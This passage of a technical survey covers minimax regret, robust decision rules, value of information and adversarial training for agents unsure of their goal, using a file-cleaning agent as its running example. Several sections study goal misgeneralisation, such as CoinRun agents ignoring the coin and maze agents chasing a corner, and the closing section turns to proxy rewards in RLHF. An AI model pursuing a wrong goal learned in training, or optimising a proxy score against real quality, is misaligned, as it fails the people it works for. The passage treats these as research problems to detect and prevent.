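If there is a finite list of goals, minimax regret is hardly more difficult than maximin. The planner finds the best achievable score V*(g) for each goal, and the designer solves

$$\min_{\pi,\; z} z \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \geq V^*(g) - U(\pi, g) \ \text{ for every } g.$$

The difficulty comes with a continuous set of weights. A maximin adversary minimises $w \cdot \mu$, which is linear in w. A regret adversary has to solve

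$$\max_{w \in W} \max_{\mu' \in P} \left[w \cdot \mu' - w \cdot \mu\right],$$

so it chooses both a goal and a rival policy that does well under that goal. The product $w \cdot \mu'$ multiplies two unknowns. For a fixed agent policy, regret is a convex function of w, which means that it is highest at a corner of W. If W contains 30 weights that can each be anything from −1 to 1, it has about a billion corners, and a corner can be better than all its neighbours without being the best. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, cite a proof by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

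Oh and Kim reduce the work by considering only rival policies that are best for some goal in the set. These policies divide the set into regions. On the shared drive, for example, the thresholds of 1/6 and 1/2 divide the blends of G1 and G2 into three regions, one for each action. Their algorithm starts in one region, crosses each of its boundaries, and uses the planner to find the best policy on the other side. Once it has visited every region, a linear program gives the minimax-regret policy. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of regions, but that number may be huge.

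Maximin is easier to solve when the adversary can choose separately at each step, but this doesn't solve the problem for regret. Rigter and colleagues claimed that it did when the uncertainties at different steps were independent, and published a step-by-step method that they called exact. Rigter withdrew the claim in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) and called the method an approximation. How much the agent loses at one step depends on the best score available afterwards, and so on choices the adversary hasn't made yet. The approximation still did well in simulated rescue missions and underwater glider trips. It did better when the adversary had to keep each choice for several steps, although the calculations then took longer.

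### The price of assuming a perfect opponent

Poker programmers have long had to decide how much to assume about an opponent. In two-player poker, a program that plays a maximin strategy can't lose on average to any opponent, as long as the players take turns going first. But it isn't designed to win as much as it could from a weak player. Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme example. A program that plays each option a third of the time breaks even on average against everyone, even someone who plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors. A program that always plays paper wins 0.25 points per round on average against that person, but loses every round to someone who switches to scissors.

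*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduces a compromise called the restricted Nash response and tests it in Texas Hold'em poker. The program starts with a model of the opponent. It then solves a game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play as well as possible. At p = 0 the result is a maximin strategy, and at p = 1 it is the best reply to the model.

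At p = 0.8 in the rock-paper-scissors example, the program plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds. It wins 1/6 of a point per round if the model is right and loses at most 1/3 if it is wrong. Solving the modified game is better than blending the two strategies by playing paper a third of the time and the maximin strategy otherwise. The blend has the same worst case but wins only 1/12 of a point per round if the model is right.

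A designer can use the same method for uncertain goals. Suppose that on the shared drive, the goal follows the designer's estimate, which gives G1 an 80% chance, with probability p, and otherwise the adversary chooses it. A is then worth 11.2p − 4, B is worth 4.8p and C is worth 1. The agent picks C if p is below 0.21, B if p is between 0.21 and 0.625, and A if p is higher. Designers who set p at two thirds or more, based on their trust in their evidence about the owner, should therefore let the agent delete all the old files, even if they expect an adversary to choose the goal the rest of the time.

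Assuming perfect play can also make an agent's decisions less accurate. Game programs usually search several moves ahead, estimate the value of the positions they reach, and work backwards, assuming each player chooses the best move. In the early 1980s, Dana Nau and Don Beal independently discovered that in infinitely many games, searching deeper makes decisions worse. Nau proved that for one family of games, a program that searches deeply enough does no better than one that picks moves at random, because more and more of the available moves end up with the same value.

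A small model shows how the errors build up. Suppose there are two moves in every position, the values of the final positions are independent, and the player to move can force a win in 61.8% of positions at every level. The program misjudges 10% of the positions where its search stops. A position is lost only if both moves lead to a win for the opponent, so misjudging either of them can make a lost position look won. The program misjudges 14% of positions after working back through two levels, 19% after four, and 25% after six.

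Zuckerman notes that in popular games such as chess and checkers, programs that search deeper almost always play better. Neighbouring positions in those games tend to have similar values, so errors in estimating them do less damage. Other researchers have shown that the problem can disappear when a program models the errors in its estimates instead of treating them as exact. An agent with noisy estimates of its candidate rewards runs a similar risk if the adversary can pick the lowest estimate at every step. If the agent doesn't allow for the noise, planning further ahead may make its worst-case scores less accurate, and the adversary may exploit errors in the estimates more than real differences between the goals.

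## Let the agent learn about its goal

The agent on the shared drive could ask its owner whether the old files matter. How much it would give up for an answer depends on its decision rule, and some rules give it no reason to ask.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the owner always answers correctly, and asking lowers the agent's score under either goal because it takes the owner's time. Once it has the answer, the agent can pick A under G1 and score 10, or pick C under G2 and score 1.

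| Rule | What the agent tracks | Without asking | With a free answer | Most it would pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin | Worst score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected value at p = 0.8 | Expected score | 7.2 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Minimax regret, single action | Largest regret | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Minimax regret, may randomise | Largest expected regret | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The maximin agent won't give up any points, even for perfect information. If G2 is right, the agent scores 1 whether or not it asks, so giving up points to ask would lower its guarantee. This result depends on where G2's zero is. With 5 points added to every G2 score, the agent can guarantee 5 by choosing B and 6 by asking, so it would give up to 1 point to ask.

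An agent that minimises its largest regret has the opposite fault and can give up too many points to learn its goal. The 2.5 points are what a Bayesian would give up for the answer under the least favourable prior, p = 1/2, and no other prior makes the answer worth more. If the agent has to choose a single action, it gives up as many as 4 points, which is more than the answer is worth at any probability of G1. At p = 0.8, giving up 4 points leaves it with an expected score of 4.2, whereas choosing A without asking would give it 7.2.

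### Savage's charge of ultrapessimism

Savage accepted the charge that Wald's version of the rule is "ultrapessimistic" and can ignore even extensive evidence, but thought that the regret version escaped it. Besides the ladder, he used an example from the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann. Someone watches n tosses of a possibly biased coin and then states a number x for the chance that the next toss is heads. The fine is (1 − x)² if it lands heads and x² if it lands tails. To minimise the largest expected fine, the forecaster has to say 1/2 even after a thousand heads in a row, because no forecast has an expected fine below 1/4 if the coin is fair. A forecaster who minimises the largest regret does use the tosses, and keeps it down to

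$$\frac{1}{4\,(1+\sqrt{n})^2}.$$

After 100 tosses this is about 0.002, while always saying 1/2 risks a regret of 0.25.

Savage also states that, for an agent using the regret rule, any observation that bears on the states lowers the largest expected regret if the least favourable prior is unique and gives every state a positive probability. The shared drive example meets this condition. As before, a message from the owner has a 70% chance of being dismissive under G1 and 30% under G2. If the agent may randomise, reading one message lowers its largest expected regret from 2.5 to 1.88.

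The condition often fails when there are more than two states. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, studied sequential problems with two final actions and finitely many states. For every payoff table with at least three states, whether it holds plain scores or regrets, some experiment makes the minimax rule ultrapessimistic.

The same fault can arise in the shared drive example. Suppose a third candidate goal, G3, gives A a score of 3, B a score of 2 and C a score of 1. G3 has little effect on the agent's regret, so the least favourable prior still divides its probability between G1 and G2. An assistant offers to say only whether G3 is right. If the assistant says no, the agent still faces an expected regret of 2.5, so it won't give up any points for the answer. A Bayesian who assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to G1, G2 and G3 would give up as much as 0.3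 points for it, because they would otherwise pick B, which scores one point less than A under G3.

Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, partly defends the regret rule. In some problems no experiment has any value to a maximin agent, whereas one can always devise an experiment that a regret-minimising agent would pay for. Sadler adds that Bayesians also refuse to pay for some relevant experiments. The owner's message is an example, since at p = 0.8 it moves the probability of G1 to 0.90 or 0.63, and the Bayesian picks A in both cases. But the two refusals differ, because the message couldn't change the Bayesian's choice, whereas the answer that the regret-minimising agent turns down could improve its choice.

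### Asking about the rewards that matter

Minimax regret can also help an agent decide what to ask. Regan and Boutilier start with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. The agent asks whether one of these rewards is at least the midpoint of its range, so either answer halves the range. The agent can put the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, so the person doesn't have to name a number.

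In Regan and Boutilier's strategy, the agent considers the reward for each action in each state. It multiplies the width of the reward's range by how often its current policy, or the rival policy the adversary compares it with, takes that action in that state. It then asks about the reward with the largest product. This is better than asking about the reward with the widest range, because learning a reward that affects neither policy can't reduce the agent's largest regret.

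In the shared drive example, suppose the owner's true goal may be any blend of G1 and G2. A's score then lies between −4 and 10, and the agent asks the owner whether the score is at least 3. If the owner says yes, A is best under every remaining blend, so choosing it carries no regret. If the owner says no, the agent picks B, whose largest possible regret has fallen from 4 to 1.

Regan and Boutilier tested the method on 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. On average, the agent found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and a provably optimal one after fewer than 100. The agent finished with 67.8% of its original uncertainty about the rewards, measured by the total width of their ranges. Asking about the widest range instead left only 15.6%, but reduced regret more slowly.

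In a second test, the agent divided computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Its regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations. An agent that used maximin to choose its questions covered about 68% of the combinations.

These simulated owners knew their rewards exactly and never made a mistake. A real person might make mistakes, and would probably not want to answer 100 questions about a problem with ten states. But the results show that an agent can act well before it has learned the whole goal.

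### When new information upsets the plan

An agent that uses a set of priors may reject its own plan when it learns something. For example, Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Suppose an agent holds a bet that pays $100 on red or yellow. The bet's worst expected payoff is $33, compared with $67 for a bet on black or yellow, so the agent pays a dealer $30 to swap.

Someone then draws a ball, and the dealer says only whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent collects $100, as it would have done with the original bet, and is $30 worse off. If it isn't, the probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1 and the probability of black between 0 and 2/3. The agent's bet on black now has a worst-case expected payoff of zero, so it pays another $30 to swap back to red. It now has its original bet and is $60 worse off.

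The agent accepted each deal willingly, yet it loses money whatever the colour. Decision theorists call this a sure loss. An agent that foresees the loss can refuse the first swap, but then it has to keep the bet it likes less. The same argument applies if the three colours are replaced with three candidate goals.

Evidence can also make an agent less certain whichever way it turns out. Statisticians call this dilation. Suppose the agent on the shared drive knows that G1 has a probability of exactly 0.8. A colleague then gives an opinion on whether the files are junk, but the colleague's accuracy could be anything from 10% to 90%. Whether the colleague says "junk" or "keep", the probability of G1 could now be anything from 0.31 to 0.97, so the agent switches from A to B. At p = 0.8, the switch lowers its expected score from 7.2 to 4.8. If the agent foresaw this, it would give up as much as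 2.4 points to avoid hearing the opinion.

The agent would do better to ignore the colleague's opinion. The colleague's accuracy might be 50%, which would make the opinion worthless, so no plan can guarantee more than the 7.2 points the agent gets by always choosing A. *When Ignorance is Bliss* proves a general result of this kind. Ignoring an observation is the minimax choice if the set of distributions contains every possible relation between the observation and the unknown quantity, the agent has no probabilities over the distributions in this set, and the scores don't depend on the observation.

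### Keeping the agent to its plan

One reply is to restrict which sets of priors an agent may use. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, discuss a proposal by the economist Larry Epstein and co-authors that the adversary should choose separately at each date and after each event. A set of priors that allows this is called rectangular, meaning that any permitted probability for the first piece of news can be combined with any permitted probabilities for what comes after it.

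If the 60 unknown balls are all black, the ball drawn can't be yellow, and if they are all yellow, a ball that isn't yellow must be red. A rectangular set lets the adversary combine these two claims and give red a probability of 1. The worst expected payoff is then zero for black or yellow and still $33 for red or yellow, so the agent prefers red or yellow throughout and never pays to swap. But it becomes consistent by discarding a fact it knew for certain, that a third of the balls are red.

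Hansen and Sargent prefer commitment. Their adversary has a total budget of nats to distribute over time. If it could start afresh after each event, it could pretend that event had been almost impossible, so that any distortion after it would use hardly any of the original budget. To prevent this, they record how much of the budget the adversary had assigned to the present situation and hold it to that amount. An agent that instead penalizes its adversary by a fixed β per nat doesn't need the record, because its preferences are already consistent over time.

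Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, changes how the agent updates. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe it in terms of a set of evaluators, each of which scores a plan f as

$$a(f) = \lambda\, E_{\mu}[f] + b.$$

Here μ is a probability distribution over everything that might happen, λ is a weight, and b is the value that events have already settled. The agent uses the lowest score in the set. When it learns that something didn't happen, it adds to b the value it would have expected from that possibility, instead of discarding that value.

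Suppose a share y of the balls in the urn is yellow. After the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, that evaluator still has 100y dollars in b. Betting on black is worth 100y + 100(2/3 − y), which is $67 whatever y is. Betting on red is worth 100y + 33, which is $33 at worst. The agent therefore keeps its bet on black and avoids the sure loss.

The drawback is that the agent's choice depends on payments it knows it won't receive. If yellow had paid nothing, the same agent would now bet on red. Hansen and Sargent find such dependence unappealing, and they keep a record of the adversary's budget to avoid it.

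Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for simple problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents in an environment where nothing justified a particular prior. When ordinary probabilities describe all the uncertainty, the agent behaves like a Bayesian.

### What a worst-case learner can guarantee

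Kosoy's programme also asks how quickly such an agent can learn. In the setting of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), the agent chooses an action in each of T rounds and sees its outcome. Each hypothesis is only a partial description of the world. For every action it gives a set of possible outcome distributions, and an adversary may choose any of them, with a new choice each round. The learner's shortfall is

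$$R_T = T V^{*} - E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\right],$$

where $r(x_t, y_t)$ is the reward for action $x_t$ and outcome $y_t$, and V* is the most that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee per round. Researchers call this regret too, but it is less demanding than Savage's, which compares the agent with someone who also knows what the adversary will choose.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to tasks with several steps. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, the shortfall grows no faster than $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, apart from logarithmic factors. They assume that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true and that the agent knows the reward function. The adversary may react to everything the agent has done. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

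If several hypotheses in its class are true, a learner with this kind of guarantee earns an average reward that approaches or exceeds the best guarantee among them, so it needn't stay as pessimistic as its broadest hypothesis. Suppose the agent cleans many drives for different owners and learns its score after each one. Under the hypothesis that either goal may be right on any drive, it can guarantee only 1 point per drive. Under the hypothesis that G1 is right with a probability of at least 0.6 each time, it can guarantee 4.4 by choosing A. If both hypotheses are true and in the learner's class, its average score approaches or exceeds 4.4.

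*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for one class of these problems. The agent begins with a small set of outcomes that it thinks the adversary can produce. It picks the action with the best worst case within that set and repeats it. If the average outcome falls outside the set, the agent enlarges the set and chooses again. The agent is therefore optimistic about what the adversary can do until it sees otherwise, which gives it a reason to try actions that a fully pessimistic agent would avoid.

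The shortfall grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ when rounds are grouped into blocks of fixed length. Kosoy and Pathak proved this bound mostly themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given their notes, improved it to roughly $\sqrt{T}$. Its algorithm penalizes outcomes outside the set and ends a block as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the shortfall over a million rounds from 10,000 to 1,000. No learner can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ by more than logarithmic factors.

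The assumptions are narrow. The actions and the outcomes each form a ball, and the reward is a known linear function of both. The true hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome that must not be nearly tangent to the outcome ball. If the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) or the actions form a general polytope, the problem becomes NP-hard.

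All three papers assume a known reward function, meaning that the agent can calculate its reward from what it sees. For an agent that is unsure of its goal, this is the most restrictive assumption. The agent could use its owner's honest ratings to calculate its reward, but if those ratings are a proxy reward, the guarantee covers only the ratings.

### Uncertainty sets that shrink with evidence

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses the agent's own beliefs to limit what the adversary can do. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the best worst case across these models. Each model predicts rewards as well as observations, so two models may differ only in the goal.

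On the shared drive, an agent with a 95% share and p = 0.8 has to keep both goals, so it picks C. After two dismissive messages, each 70% likely under G1 and 30% likely under G2, the probability of G1 rises to 95.6%, so the agent drops G2 and switches to A. Unlike the owner of Savage's ladder, the agent responds to evidence, but its cut-off doesn't depend on the stakes. If A scored −4,000 under G2, the agent would still choose A after the second message, although A's expected score would be about −166.

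Pessimism gives the agent little reason to explore, so Cohen and Hutter add a rule for when to defer to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. If the mentor in that model would do better in that world than the agent would in its own worst case, by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action.

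Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least about as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent asking the mentor falls to zero. They assume that the agent considers a countable class of environments and a countable class of mentor policies, and gives positive prior probability to the true one in each. They also assume that the rewards the agent observes never fall below some positive number.

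They also prove that, for any class of events up to a given complexity, the designer can choose the class of models and the share of belief to make it as probable as they like that the agent never causes an unprecedented event in that class. The designer doesn't have to know which event to worry about. However, the mentor may still cause one, and the ideal agent would need far too much computation to build.

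Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a similar idea to screen an agent's actions. They imagine a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data, one of whom is right. The committee's average forecast may be too low if that expert is in the minority, but the most alarming forecast can't be. Since some theories are more plausible than others, Bengio and colleagues pick the theory τ with the highest value of

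$$P(\tau \mid D)\; P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D),$$

where D is the data and x is the proposed action and its context. The probability of harm under that theory serves as the bound, and the system can reject any action whose bound is too high.

Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.9 and gives a 1% chance of harm, while a more alarming theory has a probability of 0.1 and gives a 50% chance. Multiplying each theory's probability by its chance of harm gives 0.009 and 0.05. The alarming theory has the larger product, so the bound is its 50%, although the average forecast is only 5.9%. If more data lower the alarming theory's probability to 0.01 and raise the other's to 0.99, the products become 0.005 and 0.0099, and the bound falls to 1%. An alarming theory therefore has to become much less plausible than a mild one before the system ignores it.

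With enough data, the bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and that the true theory belongs to a countable set and has a positive prior probability. It doesn't give the amount of data needed. Bengio and colleagues also prove bounds for data that aren't independent, which matters because an agent's own actions affect what it sees.

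The theorem also assumes that the theories predict different data, so it doesn't apply when the owner never mentions the old files, and the agent has to ask about them.

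## Use an adversary in training to expose a wrong goal

A designer who can score an agent on the right goal may still end up with an agent that pursues a different one. Suppose the designer trains the file-cleaning agent on thousands of simulated drives. On most of them the old files are junk, but a few drives contain a note asking people to keep the old files, and the training score takes these notes into account. An agent that deletes every old file will score almost as well as one that follows the notes, so training may never correct it.

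In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in new situations but behaves as though it had a wrong goal that happened to fit its training. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the classic demonstration, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward function was correct throughout, so this problem differs from a faulty proxy reward.

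Sometimes people can find the wrong goal by reading the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study of an agent whose policy was a readable decision tree. In training, the target was always in the top right corner of a grid and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent hadn't learned to look for the target, and the agent got stuck when the researchers moved the target or the lava. A large neural network is much harder to read, so the designer may prefer training in which an agent with a wrong goal loses points.

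### Rare cases hardly change an average

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove conditions under which ordinary training can leave a wrong goal in place. They call each training situation a level. In an uninformative level, every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one. In a revealing level, some policy that is best for the wrong goal scores more than C below the best possible score under the right goal, where scores range from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of revealing levels in training and α′ the larger share after deployment.

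Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of levels, but it never quite reaches the maximum. Suppose it can stop at any policy within ε of the best average. If α is at most ε, it can stop at a policy that is optimal for the wrong goal and scores more than α′C below the best average after deployment. Such a policy loses nothing on uninformative levels and at most 1 point on revealing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α, but after deployment it loses more than C on a share α′ of the levels.

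On the simulated drives, the training loss from ignoring notes can be small. Suppose G1 sets the scores on drives where the old files are junk, and G2 sets them on drives with a note. Deleting everything on a drive with a note then scores 5 points less than the best action. An agent that ignores notes loses an average of 0.05 points per drive in training if 1% of the training drives have them, but 5 points per drive in real use if every real drive has one.

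Minimax regret removes this problem in theory, because the adversary can fill training with revealing levels for as long as the agent does badly on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of minimax regret scores within ε of the best average on every mix of levels. They assume that the agent can see which level it is in, so one policy could be optimal in all of them. The smallest achievable maximum regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every level. If the adversary finds only a mix of levels within η of the worst, the bound becomes ε + η. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best average on every mix is within ε of minimax regret.

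These results favor minimax regret less strongly than they seem to. The result about ordinary training shows only that a wrong goal is possible, since it doesn't model which goals a neural network tends to learn. The guarantee for minimax regret is useful only if training can find a policy that gets within ε of the best in every level, which is much harder than getting within ε on average.

### Three mazes

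Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with a simulated mouse in 13-by-13 mazes with random walls.

| Maze | Right goal | Wrong goal | Uninformative levels | Revealing levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
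| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

(The classification is approximate, especially in Keys and Chests. The mouse uses up a key for each chest, so with ten keys and three chests an agent that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting spares.)

The baseline was domain randomisation, which draws training levels at random from a fixed mix. The other two methods used regret-based environment design, in which an adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is high. Robust prioritised level replay stores 4,096 levels. It repeatedly draws random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest regret. The agent trains only on stored levels. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the results if the agent's regret on them is high. In the main experiments,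 these changes could produce variations of a revealing level but couldn't turn an uninformative level into a revealing one.

To calculate regret, the adversary needs the best achievable score on a level. One version used the highest score the agent had ever reached on that level. The other computed the exact best score, which is feasible only because the mazes are simple. In Keys and Chests, this still meant checking 21,600 possible collection orders for each level.

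The researchers varied the share of revealing levels in the random draws from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on revealing levels. Domain randomisation needed a share of about 10% to teach the right goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. With smaller shares, its agents still did well on uninformative levels but competently pursued the wrong goal on revealing ones.

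The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer revealing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, they all worked with 1% revealing levels, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact best scores was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000, because the adversary trained the agent on revealing levels much more often than they came up at random. Some of the other agents still failed to reach the cheese when it was in particular positions.

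Training for longer was a poor substitute for using an adversary. In Cheese on a Dish with a share of 0.1%, domain randomisation gradually overcame the problem after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1,500 million steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million. But the regret-based runs took about twice as long for the same number of training steps (80 minutes instead of 40), because the adversary uses extra trials to estimate regret.

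The thresholds don't apply generally. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers made the dish more conspicuous by repeating it in six layers of the agent's input and putting the cheese in only one. When they gave each a single layer, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that moving the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough.

### When the adversary misjudges regret

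In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it had to estimate the best achievable score. Chests are scarce in the revealing levels, so an agent rarely gets a high score there by luck. Suppose the agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero even though it missed two chests, so the adversary has no reason to keep the level. ACCEL's ability to alter levels seems to have made this worse, because it let the adversary follow the bad estimates further.

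An adversary that picks the levels with the lowest scores doesn't need an estimate of the best achievable score, but it can keep picking levels where no agent can do well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this method in Cheese in the Corner. For most training mixes, about 80% of the stored levels had walls that cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of uninformative levels drawn at random. The agents did badly even on uninformative levels, probably because they rarely received a reward to learn from.

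Kleine Buening and colleagues foresaw this problem with an adversary that can make every reward zero. An adversary that maximises regret avoids it, because every policy has zero regret on an unsolvable level. Under maximin, the agent also has no reason to score higher on any level than the best possible score on the worst level, so it can satisfy maximin and still pursue the wrong goal.

Low scores can be a better guide for the adversary when every situation leaves room to improve and the best possible scores are hard to estimate. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) trained agents to work with unfamiliar partners while an adversary chose how often each training partner appeared. The table shows how the agents did with new partners in a game where two cooks deliver soup.

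| How training favoured partners | Average score | Worst score | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest score | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Highest regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| All equally | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |

With another set of partners, taken from a standard benchmark, the agent trained on low scores even had the smaller regret, 118 against 187. Villin and colleagues suspect this happened because their estimates of the best scores were too rough. They also ran each method only three times, and the gap in largest regret in the table is within the margin of error. Training with either adversary also gave higher average scores than treating all partners equally, perhaps because the changing mix of partners helped the agents learn faster.

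Their simpler experiment, which used exact calculations, supports training on regret. The agent played three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players score 4 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. The adversary that minimised scores always supplied a partner who defected, so the agent learned to guarantee itself 3 points but never learned how to respond to cooperation. Its largest regret with the training partners was 9.00, compared with 3.79 for the agent trained on regret.

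### When training sticks on hopeless cases

A regret-maximising adversary can also get stuck if the agent can't tell which level it is in. On drives with no note, the agent can't know whether the old files matter, and even its best mixture of actions has an expected regret of 2.5 under either goal. The adversary will keep picking those drives even though the agent has nothing left to learn from them. On drives with a note, the agent may choose at random between deleting everything and deleting only temporary files. Its expected regret there is also 2.5, so the adversary gains nothing by going back to them, and the agent has achieved minimax regret while ignoring half the notes.

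In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call this regret stagnation and propose training in stages. The agent first learns a minimax-regret policy. They then set aside the levels the adversary picked and freeze the agent's behaviour for everything it might observe in them. A new adversary looks for the highest regret in the remaining levels, and the agent may change its behaviour only where it can tell that it isn't in an earlier level. This repeats until no levels are left. The largest regret across all levels never rises, and at each stage the largest regret on the remaining levels falls or stays the same. On the simulated drives, the first stage would teach the agent what to do without a note, and the next would teach it to read the notes.

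Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this with a few stages of fixed length. In one test the agent has to pull the correct lever out of 64. When the answer is visible, it scores 1 for the right lever and −1 for a wrong one, so its regret can't exceed 2. When the answer is hidden, the scores are ten times larger, and a blind guess averages about −9.7 against a possible 10, a regret of 19.7. Prioritised level replay therefore trained almost entirely on hidden answers, and its agent failed even when it could see which lever to pull. ReMiDi's agent was always right when the answer was visible. Both agents were right about one time in 64 when it was hidden.

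ReMiDi also did better than prioritised level replay with four simulated robots that had to learn to walk. Some training levels rewarded or punished an arbitrary action instead of walking, and the robot had no way of identifying that action. The ant-shaped robot scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with prioritised level replay, and the two-legged walker scored 344 and 126 respectively.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to cause stagnation, and they acknowledge that it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that rough estimates of regret keep the adversary from settling on levels where the agent can't improve, so better estimates could make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires a way to determine whether a series of observations could have occurred in an earlier stage. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their test environments, but designers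 often can't elsewhere.

### The worst mix of situations

An adversary that picks training situations is in effect searching for a least favourable prior over them. Kleine Buening and colleagues computed such priors for several small problems. In one, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 repeatedly chooses between two slot machines whose chances of paying out are unknown. The least favourable prior for each machine's chance was roughly a Beta(0.8, 0.8) distribution, which puts slightly more probability near 0 and 1 than a uniform one. With more machines or a discount factor closer to 1, this prior shifted towards the middle. Because the hardest mix of situations depends on such details, a designer has to search for it and can't look it up in advance.

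They also compared policies on randomly generated problems with five states and two actions. The policy trained against the adversary was the most robust across six priors. It beat the best replies they found to a uniform prior and to the adversary's final prior, although the search was not guaranteed to find the true solution. A designer should therefore keep the policy trained against the adversary rather than train a new agent on the adversary's final prior.

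### What the designer has to supply

This approach depends on the reward being correct in the situations that reveal a wrong goal. That is easy with cheese in a maze, but on the simulated drives, someone has to decide how bad it is to delete a file that a note protects. Designers also make mistakes about rare situations, as Alice did when she wrote a reward function without thinking of lava. If the reward is wrong in those situations, the adversary will train the agent to pursue the wrong reward more reliably. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods should treat the goal as uncertain in rare situations, which would again require comparing candidate goals.

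The adversary also has to be able to reach revealing situations. In the mazes, the regret-based methods failed when the share of revealing levels was zero and ACCEL's changes couldn't create any. When the researchers let those changes move the cheese or alter the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL worked even at zero. Partial access also helped sometimes. In one experiment, the revealing levels put the cheese only in a limited area around the corner, but some of the regret-based agents still learned to find it anywhere in the maze. The agents trained by domain randomisation did badly however large the area was.

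For a more complicated task, the designer needs a simulator, or a learned model of the world, that can produce cases in which the right and wrong goals call for different actions. A more capable AI system could be a better adversary and find more of these cases. If no such case is available before deployment, the agent can only learn about it afterwards, for example by noticing that a situation is unfamiliar and asking an expert what to do.

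## Use pessimism when optimising a learned reward

In the mazes, the designer could calculate the right score for every level. Chatbot developers can't do this, because nobody knows how to write a reward function for a good answer, so they train a reward model on human judgements and tune the chatbot to score well on it. This proxy reward is fairly reliable for the kinds of answers people have judged and much less reliable for others.

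### How the score can rise while quality falls

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. They then ask people to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt x, and fit a reward model r so that

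$$P(y^{+} \text{ preferred to } y^{-}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})]}}$$

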